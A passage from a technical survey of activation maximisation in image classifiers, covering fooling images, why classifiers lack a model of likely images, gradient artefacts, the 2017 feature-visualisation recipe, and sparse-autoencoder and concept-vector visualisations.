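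The direct search was less successful on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59 per cent, although 45 classes reached 99 per cent or more. With pattern networks, the median was 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7 per cent on the real validation photographs it labelled correctly. Its median on all 50,000 validation photographs was 60.3 per cent.

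Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent on AlexNet's probability for a class, starting from the average ImageNet image with a little noise. They reached 99.99 per cent confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. A penalty on large pixel values made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence only to 98.6 per cent, so AlexNet's confidence is a poor measure of how recognisable an image is.

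An image can reach 99.99 per cent confidence without an unusually strong response from the class unit, because a search for high probability can succeed by lowering the other logits. But maximising the unit's activation directly can also produce unrecognisable images, such as the bell pepper static in the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues.

### What the evolved images contain

Nguyen and colleagues themselves judged that people would not recognise the images, but added that one can often see the reason for a label once one knows it. The starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball image has red stitching on white, and the remote control image has a grid of buttons. The researchers explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything that a typical member of the class has.

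Many of the images repeat one element. Pattern networks tend to repeat things anyway, so the researchers removed some of the copies by hand to test whether they affected the classifier's confidence. In many images the confidence fell slightly. The researchers concluded that classifiers tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of the overall structure of objects. The test measured the classifier's response to finished images, so its result cannot be due to gradient ascent's tendency to start new fragments all over a picture, as with the ostrich heads of 2013.

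Comparisons between networks show that the unrecognisable images contain features that several networks associate with the class, along with details that mainly affect the network used in the search. The researchers trained two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights and evolved 1,000 images with each. Both networks gave the same top label to 64.4 per cent of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreed on about 20 per cent. Chance agreement on 1,000 labels would be around 0.1 per cent. However, the two AlexNets agreed with at least 99 per cent confidence on only 6.1 per cent of the images.

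AlexNet was hardest to fool on dog and cat classes. ImageNet has far more classes for dogs and cats than for, say, cars. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have learned dogs and cats more thoroughly because it saw more photographs of them. Alternatively, it may be hard to find an image that scores high for one breed of spaniel and low for all the others, as a high softmax probability requires. Maximising logits would help to separate these explanations, because the logit for one breed can rise even if the logits for other breeds rise too.

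### Newer classifiers

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and extended them to ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They also tried an even simpler search, called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, picks one colour value of one pixel at random, replaces it with a random value, and keeps the change only if the confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence, in per cent, over the 1,000 classes. A query is one image shown to the network.

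| Search | AlexNet, 2014 | AlexNet, 2025 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern networks, original settings | 88.11 | 90.81 | 51.62 | 79.48 |
| Independent pixels, 8,000 queries per class | 21.59 | 25.89 | 28.67 | 95.08 |
| Independent pixels, 50,000 queries per class | – | 99.91 | 79.51 | 99.49 |
| SPOOF, 50,000 queries per class | – | 96.85 | 98.02 | 99.61 |

The AlexNet figures from 2014 hold up, but AlexNet's low confidence in images made of independent pixels depended on the length of the search. With about six times as many queries, the median confidence rises from 26 to almost 100 per cent. SPOOF changes fewer than 4 per cent of the pixels on average, so these networks can assign almost full confidence to a nearly black picture. Mean confidence under SPOOF was lower than the medians, at 75 per cent for AlexNet and 80 per cent for ResNet-50, because the method failed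 on a good number of classes.

The newest of these designs dates from 2020, and Gupta and colleagues overstate its standing by calling it arguably the state of the art. Classifiers have improved on other unusual inputs. According to *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted photographs, the best models now match or slightly exceed human accuracy. But that is a different test, because a distorted photograph began as a picture of the right object.

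Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, bears more directly on whether responses weaken away from photographs. He starts with a photograph $x$ that a network labels correctly as $y$, and looks for a changed image $x'$ such that

$$D(x, x') > \epsilon_l \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two images, $\epsilon_l$ is a large minimum distance, and $f$ gives the network's label. At each step the program moves the image along the gradient that preserves the label, and pushes it back out if it comes too close to the original. The objects turn into colour noise while the network's confidence stays at about 100 per cent. This happened with networks for MNIST, for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and for ImageNet.

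On CIFAR-10, a second network trained independently still recognised 48.5 per cent of the most altered images, compared with only about 15 per cent with random noise of the same magnitude. The altered images therefore retain some information about the class, perhaps left over from the original photographs. Borji also tested five people and confirmed the gap between human and network performance on these images, but five is too few to say how large the gap is. If the networks' strongest responses lay close to the photographs, we would expect their confidence to fall with distance from them, but it did not.

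### Retraining on the images

One remedy is to collect such images, label them as a separate class, and retrain the network. Nguyen and colleagues did this with images from pattern networks. For LeNet, they added 6,000 images as an eleventh class, retrained the network, evolved new images against it, and added some of those to the class. They repeated this through fifteen networks, by which point the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for newly evolved images varied between networks and fell as low as 72.5 per cent, but it was 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth.

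For AlexNet, they added 9,000 images as a 1,001st class, about seven times the usual number for one class. This time the median confidence for new images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, and the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed the same. But the retrained network also put 45 out of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures into the new class, although it had never seen pictures like them, so it had apparently learned to recognise the style of images that pattern networks produce. That makes the same search harder, but it does not necessarily give the network a more accurate representation of a class such as starfish.

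Gupta and colleagues found much less benefit. After retraining with 12,000 such images, the pattern-network medians were 84 per cent for AlexNet, 60 for ResNet-50 and 75 for ViT-B/16, and SPOOF reached at least 97 per cent on all three. The exception was ResNet-50 with independent pixels, where the median fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent. These results are consistent with those from 2014, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, whereas the 2014 experiment trained the whole network for about ten days. They also allowed SPOOF three times as many queries after retraining. Their claim that such retraining offers "no meaningful resilience" is therefore too strong in general, though it fairly describes SPOOF against a retrained last layer.

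### A classifier has no model of likely images

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the unrecognisable images mainly to the type of model. A classifier is a discriminative model, which estimates $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of label $c$ given image $x$. To know what images of a class typically look like, we need $p(x \mid c)$. Bayes' rule connects the two, as it did for the hidden units of 2009:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\, p(x)$$

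An image is typical of a class only if it fits the label and is also a likely image. The search gets $p(c \mid x)$ from the classifier but has no estimate of $p(x)$.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a pepper a probability of 0.9 for "bell pepper", and gives a particular image of static 0.9999. The search compares only these probabilities, so it selects the static. Now suppose the photograph is a million times as likely as that static among all images one might come across, which is surely an underestimate. Then $p(x \mid c)$ is about 900,000 times higher for the photograph, and the small difference between the classifier's probabilities hardly matters once $p(x)$ is included.

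Maximising the logit doesn't solve this. If a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, its logits must have the form

$$a_c(x) = \log p(x \mid c) + \log p(c) + k(x)$$

where $k(x)$ can be any function of the image that is the same for every class. The softmax cancels $k(x)$, and training judges the network only by the output of the softmax, so the training loss cannot favour one choice of $k(x)$ over another. If $k(x)$ happened to be zero everywhere, the image with the highest logit would be the most probable image of the class. If $k(x)$ were $-\log p(x)$, the logit would equal $\log p(c \mid x)$, and maximising it would be no different from maximising the probability. Even a perfect classifier can therefore have logits that peak far from any photograph.

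The classifier also has to divide its probability among the labels it was trained on, even when the image is random static. Image space has so many dimensions that the region the classifier assigns to a class can be vastly larger than the part that photographs of the class occupy. According to Nguyen and colleagues, confidence can be very high deep inside such a region, far from both the photographs and the boundary with other classes.

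Detecting these images also seems to require some information about $p(x)$. In Borji's experiments, detectors that relied on the network's confidence caught none of the altered images. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of real pictures caught all of them, until Borji changed the search to evade it too.

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues expected that a model of $p(x)$ would make networks harder to fool, but no such model could yet handle images as varied as ImageNet's. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) introduced the update rule that the 2019 survey adopted, with separate terms for the label and for $p(x)$. The 2016 paper describes the 2014 images as the result of omitting the $p(x)$ term.

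Even with a correct $p(x)$, the most probable image may not be typical. If the 154,587 input values of CaffeNet followed independent normal distributions with a variance of 1, the most probable image would be the average image, but a randomly drawn image would lie about 393 units away from it. To get typical images, one has to sample from $p(x \mid c)$ instead of looking for its peak.

### Where the high-frequency patterns come from

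A search can end far from any photograph because $p(x)$ is missing. The result so often looks like static for other reasons, including the way convolutional networks reduce the size of an image.

A convolutional layer with a stride of 2 applies its weights at every second position. During backpropagation, each pixel receives a contribution from every position at which the weights covered it. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) shows that this can produce a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. If the weights are three pixels wide, neighbouring pixels alternate between one contribution and two. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others.

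Even coverage does not prevent the problem. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example with a 16 by 16 image and the weights

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a stride of 2, the weights cover each pixel once. If the target is the sum of all the outputs, the gradient is −1 for one pixel in every block of four and 1 for the other three, so it forms a regular grid even though the image is uniform. Layers with a single weight per channel and a stride of 2 are an extreme case. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain such layers, and according to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023), only a quarter of the positions in these layers' input receive any gradient through them.

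Max-pooling also shrinks the picture, by keeping only the largest number in each small block. Backpropagation then sends the whole gradient to that number's position and none to its neighbours. Odena et al. suspected that this causes the less regular patterns that appear alongside the checkerboards.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much high-frequency variation the gradient contains at each layer of a ResNet50, and found a jump at every max-pooling step. The measurements differed clearly when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the block. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend to the trained one. Some of the high-frequency variation must come from the architecture, since an untrained network has learned nothing about photographs.

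The patterns come from correctly calculated gradients. Changing a pixel with a large gradient does affect the unit more, and Odena and colleagues remark that the network ends up depending on some pixels much more than others "for no good reason". This uneven dependence seems to matter little for photographs. Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used what remained to predict how the network's output would change when a photograph changed slightly. The prediction was almost as good as with the full gradient. But a search adds the gradient to the same image many times, so a component that matters little in a single step can build up until it dominates the image.

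Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, and *Feature Visualization* says that its authors do not fully understand why the patterns form. The direct evolutionary search and SPOOF use no gradients but also produce noise or scattered dots. The transformer ViT-B/16 has no max-pooling and was the easiest network to fool with independent pixels. Pattern networks draw regular shapes without static, but people still cannot tell what most of them are supposed to be. Strides and pooling may account for much of the texture in images made by gradient ascent, but the failure to resemble photographs is more general.

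### An example with two features

A network may also respond to fine detail because fine detail is good evidence for the class. The following example is a constructed illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose each image has only two features. The coarse feature could be the brightness of a large area, and the fine feature a faint difference between neighbouring pixels. There are two equally common classes, A and B, and both features follow independent bell curves:

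- The coarse feature averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a variance of 100.
- The fine feature averages 0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B, with a variance of 0.01.

The averages thus differ by 2 in the coarse feature and by only 0.1 in the fine one. But the coarse feature varies so much within each class that a difference of 2 is hard to detect. For bell curves like these, the best weight for a feature is the difference between the averages divided by the variance:

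$$w = \left( \frac{2}{100},\ \frac{0.1}{0.01} \right) = (0.02,\ 10)$$

The logit for class A against class B is then 0.02 times the coarse feature plus 10 times the fine feature. This logit differs by $0.02 \times 2 + 10 \times 0.1 = 1.04$ between the average images of the two classes. The fine feature contributes 1.00 of this difference, or about 96 per cent. A classifier that uses both features is right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for the fine feature alone and 54.0 per cent for the coarse feature alone.

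Now maximise the logit with the norm fixed at 10.05, which is typical of images in this example. As with any weighted sum, the best image is a rescaled copy of the weights:

| | Coarse feature | Fine feature | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average image of class A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Usual variation within class A (one standard deviation) | 10 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Synthetic image | 0.02 | 10.05 | 100.5 |

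The synthetic image consists almost entirely of the fine feature, at a level 100 standard deviations above the average for class A. No real image of either class resembles it. The classifier gives the average class A image a probability of about 63 per cent of belonging to class A, and the synthetic image almost 100 per cent. Training worked as well as it could and the search found the true maximum, so the synthetic image fails to resemble the training data only because the classifier's strongest response occurs far from that data.

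Yet the synthetic image correctly shows that the unit relies mainly on the fine feature. It exaggerates how much, because it contains 500 times as much of the fine feature as of the coarse one, while the fine feature supplies only 25 times as much of the evidence. The conclusion also depends on the unit being a weighted sum with the same weights for every image. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, so a feature that dominates in images far from the photographs may contribute much less to the network's response to real ones.

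## Constraints that use little or no image data: the 2017 recipe

An image made almost entirely of fine detail may be informative, but researchers studying how a network handles photographs usually prefer a recognisable picture, so they use constraints that limit fine detail. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sorted the constraints that researchers had tried by 2017 and combined some of them into a recipe that is still in use. They applied it to GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1.

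### Penalties on roughness

The most direct constraint is the penalty on total variation. *SALVE* uses this version:

$$TV(x) = \sum_p \sqrt{d_p^2 + r_p^2}$$

Here $p$ runs over every colour value of every pixel, $d_p$ is the difference between this value and the same colour in the pixel below, and $r_p$ is the difference from the pixel to the right. The search maximises the activation minus $\lambda\, TV(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A row of ten pixels that alternate between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 9, because neighbours differ nine times. A row of five 0s followed by five 1s has a total variation of only 1, so static is penalised far more than a single outline.

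But the outline still adds to the penalty. In a greyscale image, a straight edge between a black area and a white one adds 1 for every pixel of its length. An edge 100 pixels long will remain only if it raises the activation by more than $100\lambda$. Turning the edge into a gradual slope does not lower the penalty, because the small differences add up to the same total. The penalty therefore tends to remove edges or reduce their contrast, and it affects fur or feathers, which consist largely of edges, more than smooth objects.

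Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar purpose. Its effect is easiest to calculate with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The slow waves change gradually across the whole picture, and the fastest alternate from one pixel to the next. A standard (Gaussian) blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a wave of frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, by

$$b_f = \exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2)$$

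One blur with a width of half a pixel removes about 71 per cent of a wave that alternates between neighbouring pixels, but only 0.5 per cent of a wave 32 pixels long. Ten such blurs leave almost none of the shorter wave and 95 per cent of the longer one, if nothing restores them.

The penalty of 2013 also shrinks the image at every step, but by the same factor throughout. Blurring is equivalent to a version of that penalty with a different strength $\lambda_f$ for each wave:

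$$R(x) = \sum_f \lambda_f \, |\hat{x}_f|^2, \qquad \lambda_f = \frac{1 - b_f}{2\epsilon}$$

where $\hat{x}_f$ is the strength of the wave in the image and $\epsilon$ is the step size. A sharp edge contains fast waves as well as slow ones, so blurring softens it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert name this as the drawback of both methods: they discourage real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of a similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better.

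### Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale

For transformation robustness, the program applies a random transformation $\tau$ to the image at every step before it computes the activation. Over many steps, the search approximately maximises the average activation

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

The stride-2 example in the previous section shows why this works. For a uniform image, the gradient was 1 for three pixels in every block of four and −1 for the fourth. If the image moves by one pixel, the −1 falls on a different pixel. Over many random shifts, every pixel receives −1 about a quarter of the time, so its average gradient is $(1 + 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5$. The averaged gradient therefore brightens all pixels equally instead of producing a grid.

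Shifts affect a curve or an eye much less. If the target is a whole channel, another neuron in that channel detects the shifted pattern, so the average activation hardly changes.

Rotating or scaling an image moves pixels more the farther they are from the centre. A 5-degree rotation moves a pixel 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, while a 5 per cent enlargement moves it by 5. Both operations also require estimating colours between the original pixels, which usually blurs the image slightly and so mildly penalises fine detail.

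According to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a more general constraint on high frequencies. Using them assumes that whatever the unit detects still counts as the same thing after a small shift or rotation, which is reasonable for objects in photographs. However, the resulting images will not show how much a network depends on particular pixel positions, even though this dependence is a real property of the network.

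### Fourier coordinates and decorrelated colours

The third part of the recipe changes how quickly fine detail can build up. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts a list of numbers $s$, one for each wave, and a program turns them into an image. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026), which uses the technique to picture a class hidden in a classifier, gives an explicit formula. Without the final function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

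$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(\kappa \odot s), \qquad \kappa_f = \frac{1}{\max(f,\, 1/N)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves to form an image and $N$ is the longer side of the image in pixels. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how strongly the formula favours slow waves. The maximum in the denominator prevents division by zero for the overall brightness, which has a frequency of zero.

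For an image 128 pixels wide and $\alpha = 1$, the scale $\kappa_f$ is 128 for the slowest wave and 2 for one that alternates between neighbouring pixels. Plain gradient ascent applies this scale twice, once in the gradient with respect to $s$ and once when the program converts $s$ back into an image. For the same pixel gradient, the slow wave therefore grows $64^2 = 4{,}096$ times as fast as the alternating one. The recipe uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each number's step by the recent size of its gradient. All the numbers in $s$ then change at roughly similar rates, so the slow wave grows closer to 64 times as fast.

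Scaling the waves leaves every image available to the search, and the images with the highest activation stay the same. Mathematicians call such a change of coordinates preconditioning. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it might eventually reach the same images. But with all other constraints switched off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

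If a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, the choice of coordinates affects the image however long the search runs, because the activation has no maximum for searches to converge on. For a deeper unit whose activation has many peaks, the coordinates can also determine which peak the search reaches.

The scaling is essential because a Fourier transform without it only rotates the coordinates, apart from a constant factor, and gradient ascent then takes the same path if the step size is adjusted. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the smoothness of their images to Fourier coordinates, but their printed algorithm uses plain gradient ascent without the factor $\kappa$. Unless their program scales the waves, the random transformations in the algorithm are a more likely cause.

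Even scaled coordinates may not be enough. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain responses, and searches for images that activate the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. The region's predicted response, divided by the average for the other regions, was 3.59 when the search used full-size images from the start, and rose to 13.33 when it began with 64 by 64 pixels and moved to 128 and then 256. Adding colour let high-frequency texture back in, which raised the response without making the image more like a face. The main results therefore use grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, which are easier to interpret but cannot show any preference the region has for colour or very fine texture.

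Colours need separate treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training set. If $C$ is the resulting 3 by 3 table of covariances, one can find a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = C$ and write the colour of each pixel as $Lu$, where the three numbers in $u$ vary independently. For just two colours with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9,

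$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first number in $u$ by 1 raises the two colours by 1 and 0.9, which is almost a pure change in brightness. Raising the second number by 1 changes only the second colour, and by less than half as much. The search can therefore change an area's brightness more easily than create strong colour contrasts.

### The published settings

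Unless they noted otherwise, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the images in their article with 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in Fourier coordinates with decorrelated colours. At each step, they transformed the image in this order:

1. Pad it by 16 pixels, so that its borders do not cause artefacts.
2. Shift it randomly by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
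4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The list includes neither total variation nor blurring. These images are smooth because of the transformations and the coordinates, along with any tendency of the unit itself to respond more strongly to smooth patterns. Olah and his co-authors thought that combining the transformations and coordinates gave better pictures than using either alone, but they judged by eye and acknowledged that a fair comparison was difficult because each method needs its own settings.

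### Several images for one unit

A recognisable picture can still mislead if it shows only one of the things a unit detects. The plain search for unit 143 in GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer produced what looked like the tops of dog heads, with eyes and downward-curving edges. Someone who saw only this picture might conclude that the unit detects dog heads.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimised several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they calculated a Gram matrix from the responses of a layer's channels:

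$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} h_i(x,y)\, h_j(x,y)$$

Here $h_i(x,y)$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. An entry is large if two channels respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum covers all positions, moving an eye from the left of the picture to the right barely changes the matrix, so the search cannot satisfy the term just by rearranging the same parts. The diversity term is the negative sum of the similarities between all pairs of images $a$ and $b$:

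$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{a \neq b} g_a \cdot g_b$$

where $g_a$ contains the entries of the Gram matrix of image $a$ as one long list, scaled to a norm of 1. The search maximises this term together with the activations.

For unit 143, some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, but the texture of fur remained. Photographs broadly confirmed that the unit responds to this texture, and one that activated it showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The earlier dog-head image did show something that excites the unit, but it made the eyes and the shape of the head seem necessary.

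In higher layers, the term can reveal different objects. It produced several types of ball for unit 9 in mixed5a, and cats, foxes and cars for unit 55 in mixed4e. Unit 55 appears to be the cat-and-car unit that Olah and colleagues later described in *Zoom In*. No single picture could represent it, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert take such cases as a sign that individual neurons may not be the right parts of a network to study.

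The diversity term weakens the argument that everything in a synthetic image is there because it made the unit fire. *Feature Visualization* reports that the term can add unrelated things, such as eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways. For example, it may not produce separate images of a football and a golf ball. An element that appears in all the images is therefore better evidence of what makes the unit fire than one that appears in only some, and photographs can help decide doubtful cases.

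### How much of the picture comes from photographs

The random transformations contain no measurements of images. The colour correlations do, so by a strict definition they are a natural-image prior, though one with only six different numbers. The frequency scaling is harder to classify. The formula for $\kappa$ requires no image data, but researchers choose it because low frequencies are much stronger than high ones in photographs, a pattern it roughly matches when $\alpha = 1$.

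These statistics describe no objects. A random image that has them looks like soft, muted clouds, so they cannot supply an eye or a wheel. However, they can change the balance between coarse and fine features in the result, as the two-feature example shows. In that example, the standard deviation within each class is 10 for the coarse feature and 0.1 for the fine one, and the classifier's weights are 0.02 and 10. Decorrelated coordinates measure each feature in its own standard deviations, $u_1 = x_1/10$ and $u_2 = x_2/0.1$, and the logit becomes

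$$0.02 \times 10\, u_1 + 10 \times 0.1\, u_2 = 0.2\, u_1 + u_2$$

With a fixed norm in these coordinates, the best $u$ is proportional to $(0.2,\ 1)$. Converting back multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, so the image is proportional to $(2,\ 0.1)$, which is the difference between the average images of the two classes. This happens because the classifier's weights are that difference divided by the variances, and the change of coordinates multiplies them by the variances.

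A typical image in the example has a norm of about 1.5 in decorrelated coordinates. With this budget, the result compares as follows:

| | Coarse feature | Fine feature | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average image of class A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Synthetic image, fixed norm in the original coordinates | 0.02 | 10.05 | 100.5 |
| Synthetic image, fixed norm in decorrelated coordinates | 2.94 | 0.147 | 1.53 |

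The new image is the average class A image with about three times the contrast, and it would fit in with other images of that class. Its coarse feature is a fifth of a standard deviation above the class average, and its fine feature is about one standard deviation above. The classifier gives it an 82 per cent probability of belonging to class A.

But the image is misleading about what the classifier uses. The coarse feature is 20 times as large as the fine one but contributes less than 4 per cent of the logit. A viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects brightness, although brightness alone classifies only 54 per cent of images correctly. The decorrelated search hides the fine feature, which the unconstrained search exaggerated. So a picture's resemblance to the data is not evidence that it shows what the unit relies on.

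The class difference came from the logit, since the coordinates contain only the two variances. Still, the result depends heavily on whether the assumed variances are right. With the same classifier, assuming a variance of 1 for the fine feature instead of 0.01 would make the image proportional to $(2,\ 10)$, with five times as much of the fine feature as of the coarse one.

*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) varies this assumption. The researchers trained a network on more than 100,000 microscope images of nerve cells from healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. To picture what it had learned, they used Fourier coordinates with four values of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 1.6, which controlled how coarse or fine the pictures looked. For their images of 128 by 128 pixels, the formula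 above makes the slowest wave about 5 times as easy to change as the fastest at $\alpha = 0.4$, and nearly 800 times as easy at $\alpha = 1.6$. They combined each value with four sizes of random shift and three random starts, producing 48 pictures for each feature.

This seems a sensible way to use the method, because a structure that appears in all 48 pictures is unlikely to be a product of the scaling. The coarseness of any one picture is little evidence about the network, since the researchers chose it. They also added a penalty that favours dark backgrounds, which suits fluorescence microscopy, where cells glow against black. The penalty uses no measurements from the images, but it is based on what the researchers knew about them. A method from 2023 restricts the search further by fixing the strength of every wave to its average in photographs.

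### Features and concept vectors in 2025 and 2026

Because some units respond to several different things, like the one for cats, foxes and cars, researchers have applied activation maximisation to combinations of neurons. One way to find such combinations is to use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a list of features, only a few of which should be active for any one image. Researchers hope each feature will represent a single thing.

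*SALVE* trains one on ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier adapted to Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The last step before the logits averages each of 512 channels over all positions. The autoencoder turns these 512 numbers into features $Z$ and rebuilds them by minimising

$$\lVert A - \hat{A} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert Z \rVert_1$$

where $A$ contains the original activations and $\hat{A}$ the rebuilt ones. The second term adds up the absolute values of the features, so it favours solutions in which most of them are close to zero. One feature usually dominated each class.

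The image search for the feature that dominated the "golf ball" class started from noise. Circular shapes emerged first, and the final image showed objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. The search used no colour correlations or frequency scaling, so this result was recognisable without those parts of the 2017 recipe. However, the feature is a weighted sum of the same 512 averages from which the network computes its logits, so the image is close to an ordinary class image. Averaging over positions also favours repeated texture, as it does for a single channel.

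*SALVE* also tests what the features do. Weakening the weights associated with the "church" feature reduced accuracy for churches almost to zero, with little effect on other classes. This confirms that the classifier uses the feature, but not that people would interpret a synthetic image of it correctly. Another feature responded to tower-like shapes in both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected. The evidence for calling it a tower feature came from photographs, not from activation maximisation.

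Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared autoencoder features with single channels. They optimised the compressed code from which the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces a picture. Most images for single channels had no clear meaning, even when the activation was very high. One channel's activation reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation, but its images mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur. Many autoencoder features gave more consistent images, such as roses, cables or human figures.

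They also varied the constraints one at a time. Reducing the high frequencies in the gradient gave equal or better results in nearly every comparison. Mild total variation and smoothing helped the single channels, but Szokalski and Modrzejewski used neither on the autoencoder features, which were too sensitive to smoothing. For one feature, stronger random transformations turned a muddy texture into cables, which also appeared in that feature's dataset examples. A constraint can therefore lead the search to a different, more informative peak, as well as remove noise from the one it would otherwise have reached.

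In the layer they studied, all of these runs ended in noise when they began from a random start. The researchers had to begin with a picture the generator had produced while they artificially strengthened the feature, and such a picture contains a great deal of information about natural images. Feature 9984 gave one result that is hard to attribute to the starting picture. It consistently produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, but the generator's own pictures for it showed no such pattern. The dataset examples shared the diagonal layout, but their content varied so much that the layout was not obvious from them alone. The comparison covers one layer of one model, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the pictures by eye.

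Concept vectors start from a human idea instead of a learned list. To obtain one for "car", a researcher collects photographs with and without cars and trains a simple classifier to separate the network's activations for the two groups. The classifier's weights form the vector. *Probing the Probes* does this for 148 concepts in ResNet50, with 50 photographs in each group, and then searches for an image whose activations $f_l(x)$ in the chosen layer $l$ point in the direction of the vector $v$:

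$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{f_l(x) \cdot v}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert}$$

The search used a public implementation of the 2017 recipe. The images for "car" showed pieces of road and vegetation, which suggests that the vector had learned cars' usual surroundings as well as cars. Accuracy did not reveal this. The researchers trained a second set of vectors only on photographs that the first classifier had wrongly identified as containing the concept. These vectors still detected the concepts with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the normal ones. When the researchers removed the part that the two "car" vectors had in common, the road and vegetation became much less prominent in the synthetic image.

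In the two-feature example, the classifier's weights and the difference between the class averages point in almost perpendicular directions. For the real concepts in the paper, the two kinds of vector were surprisingly similar, and their synthetic images were usually indistinguishable. One possible reason is that each classifier had only 100 training photographs, too few to learn how a much larger number of activations vary together. For such vectors, making an image look like the data may therefore conflict much less with showing what the classifier relies on than it does in the example.

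However, the synthetic images did not show that the vectors for "building" and some other concepts often responded to the upper corners of a photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. The researchers found this shortcut by mapping which parts of real photographs contributed to the classifier's decision, and report that other visualisation methods do not easily detect it. Random shifts and rotations may make such a preference harder to see, because they keep moving the image's content relative to its corners.

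## What changes when natural-image knowledge is added

The 2017 recipe takes only a few colour statistics from photographs, and many of its images still look artificial. Methods that take much more from photographs produce images that are easier to recognise, but it is harder to tell how much of each image reflects the network.

### Searching through a trained generator

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images by adjusting the input to a generator instead of adjusting pixels directly. The generator is a second network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 numbers that CaffeNet's sixth layer produces for each one. They trained it to make pictures that matched the original pixels, that caused similar activations in CaffeNet's convolutional layers, and that another network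 would classify as photographs while it was learning to tell the two apart.

The search looks for the code whose picture activates the unit most:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big( a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \big)$$

Here $y$ is the code, $G(y)$ the picture, $a$ the activation of the chosen unit, and $\lambda$ a small weight of 0.005. Both networks stay fixed. After each step the program keeps every number in the code within a range calculated from real photographs, which improved the pictures considerably. The information from photographs therefore consists of these ranges and what the generator learned from ImageNet.

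The generator changes what a step can do. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the pixels, and let $J$ be the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. The gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top g$, so a small step of size $\epsilon$ changes the picture by about

$$\epsilon \, J J^\top g$$

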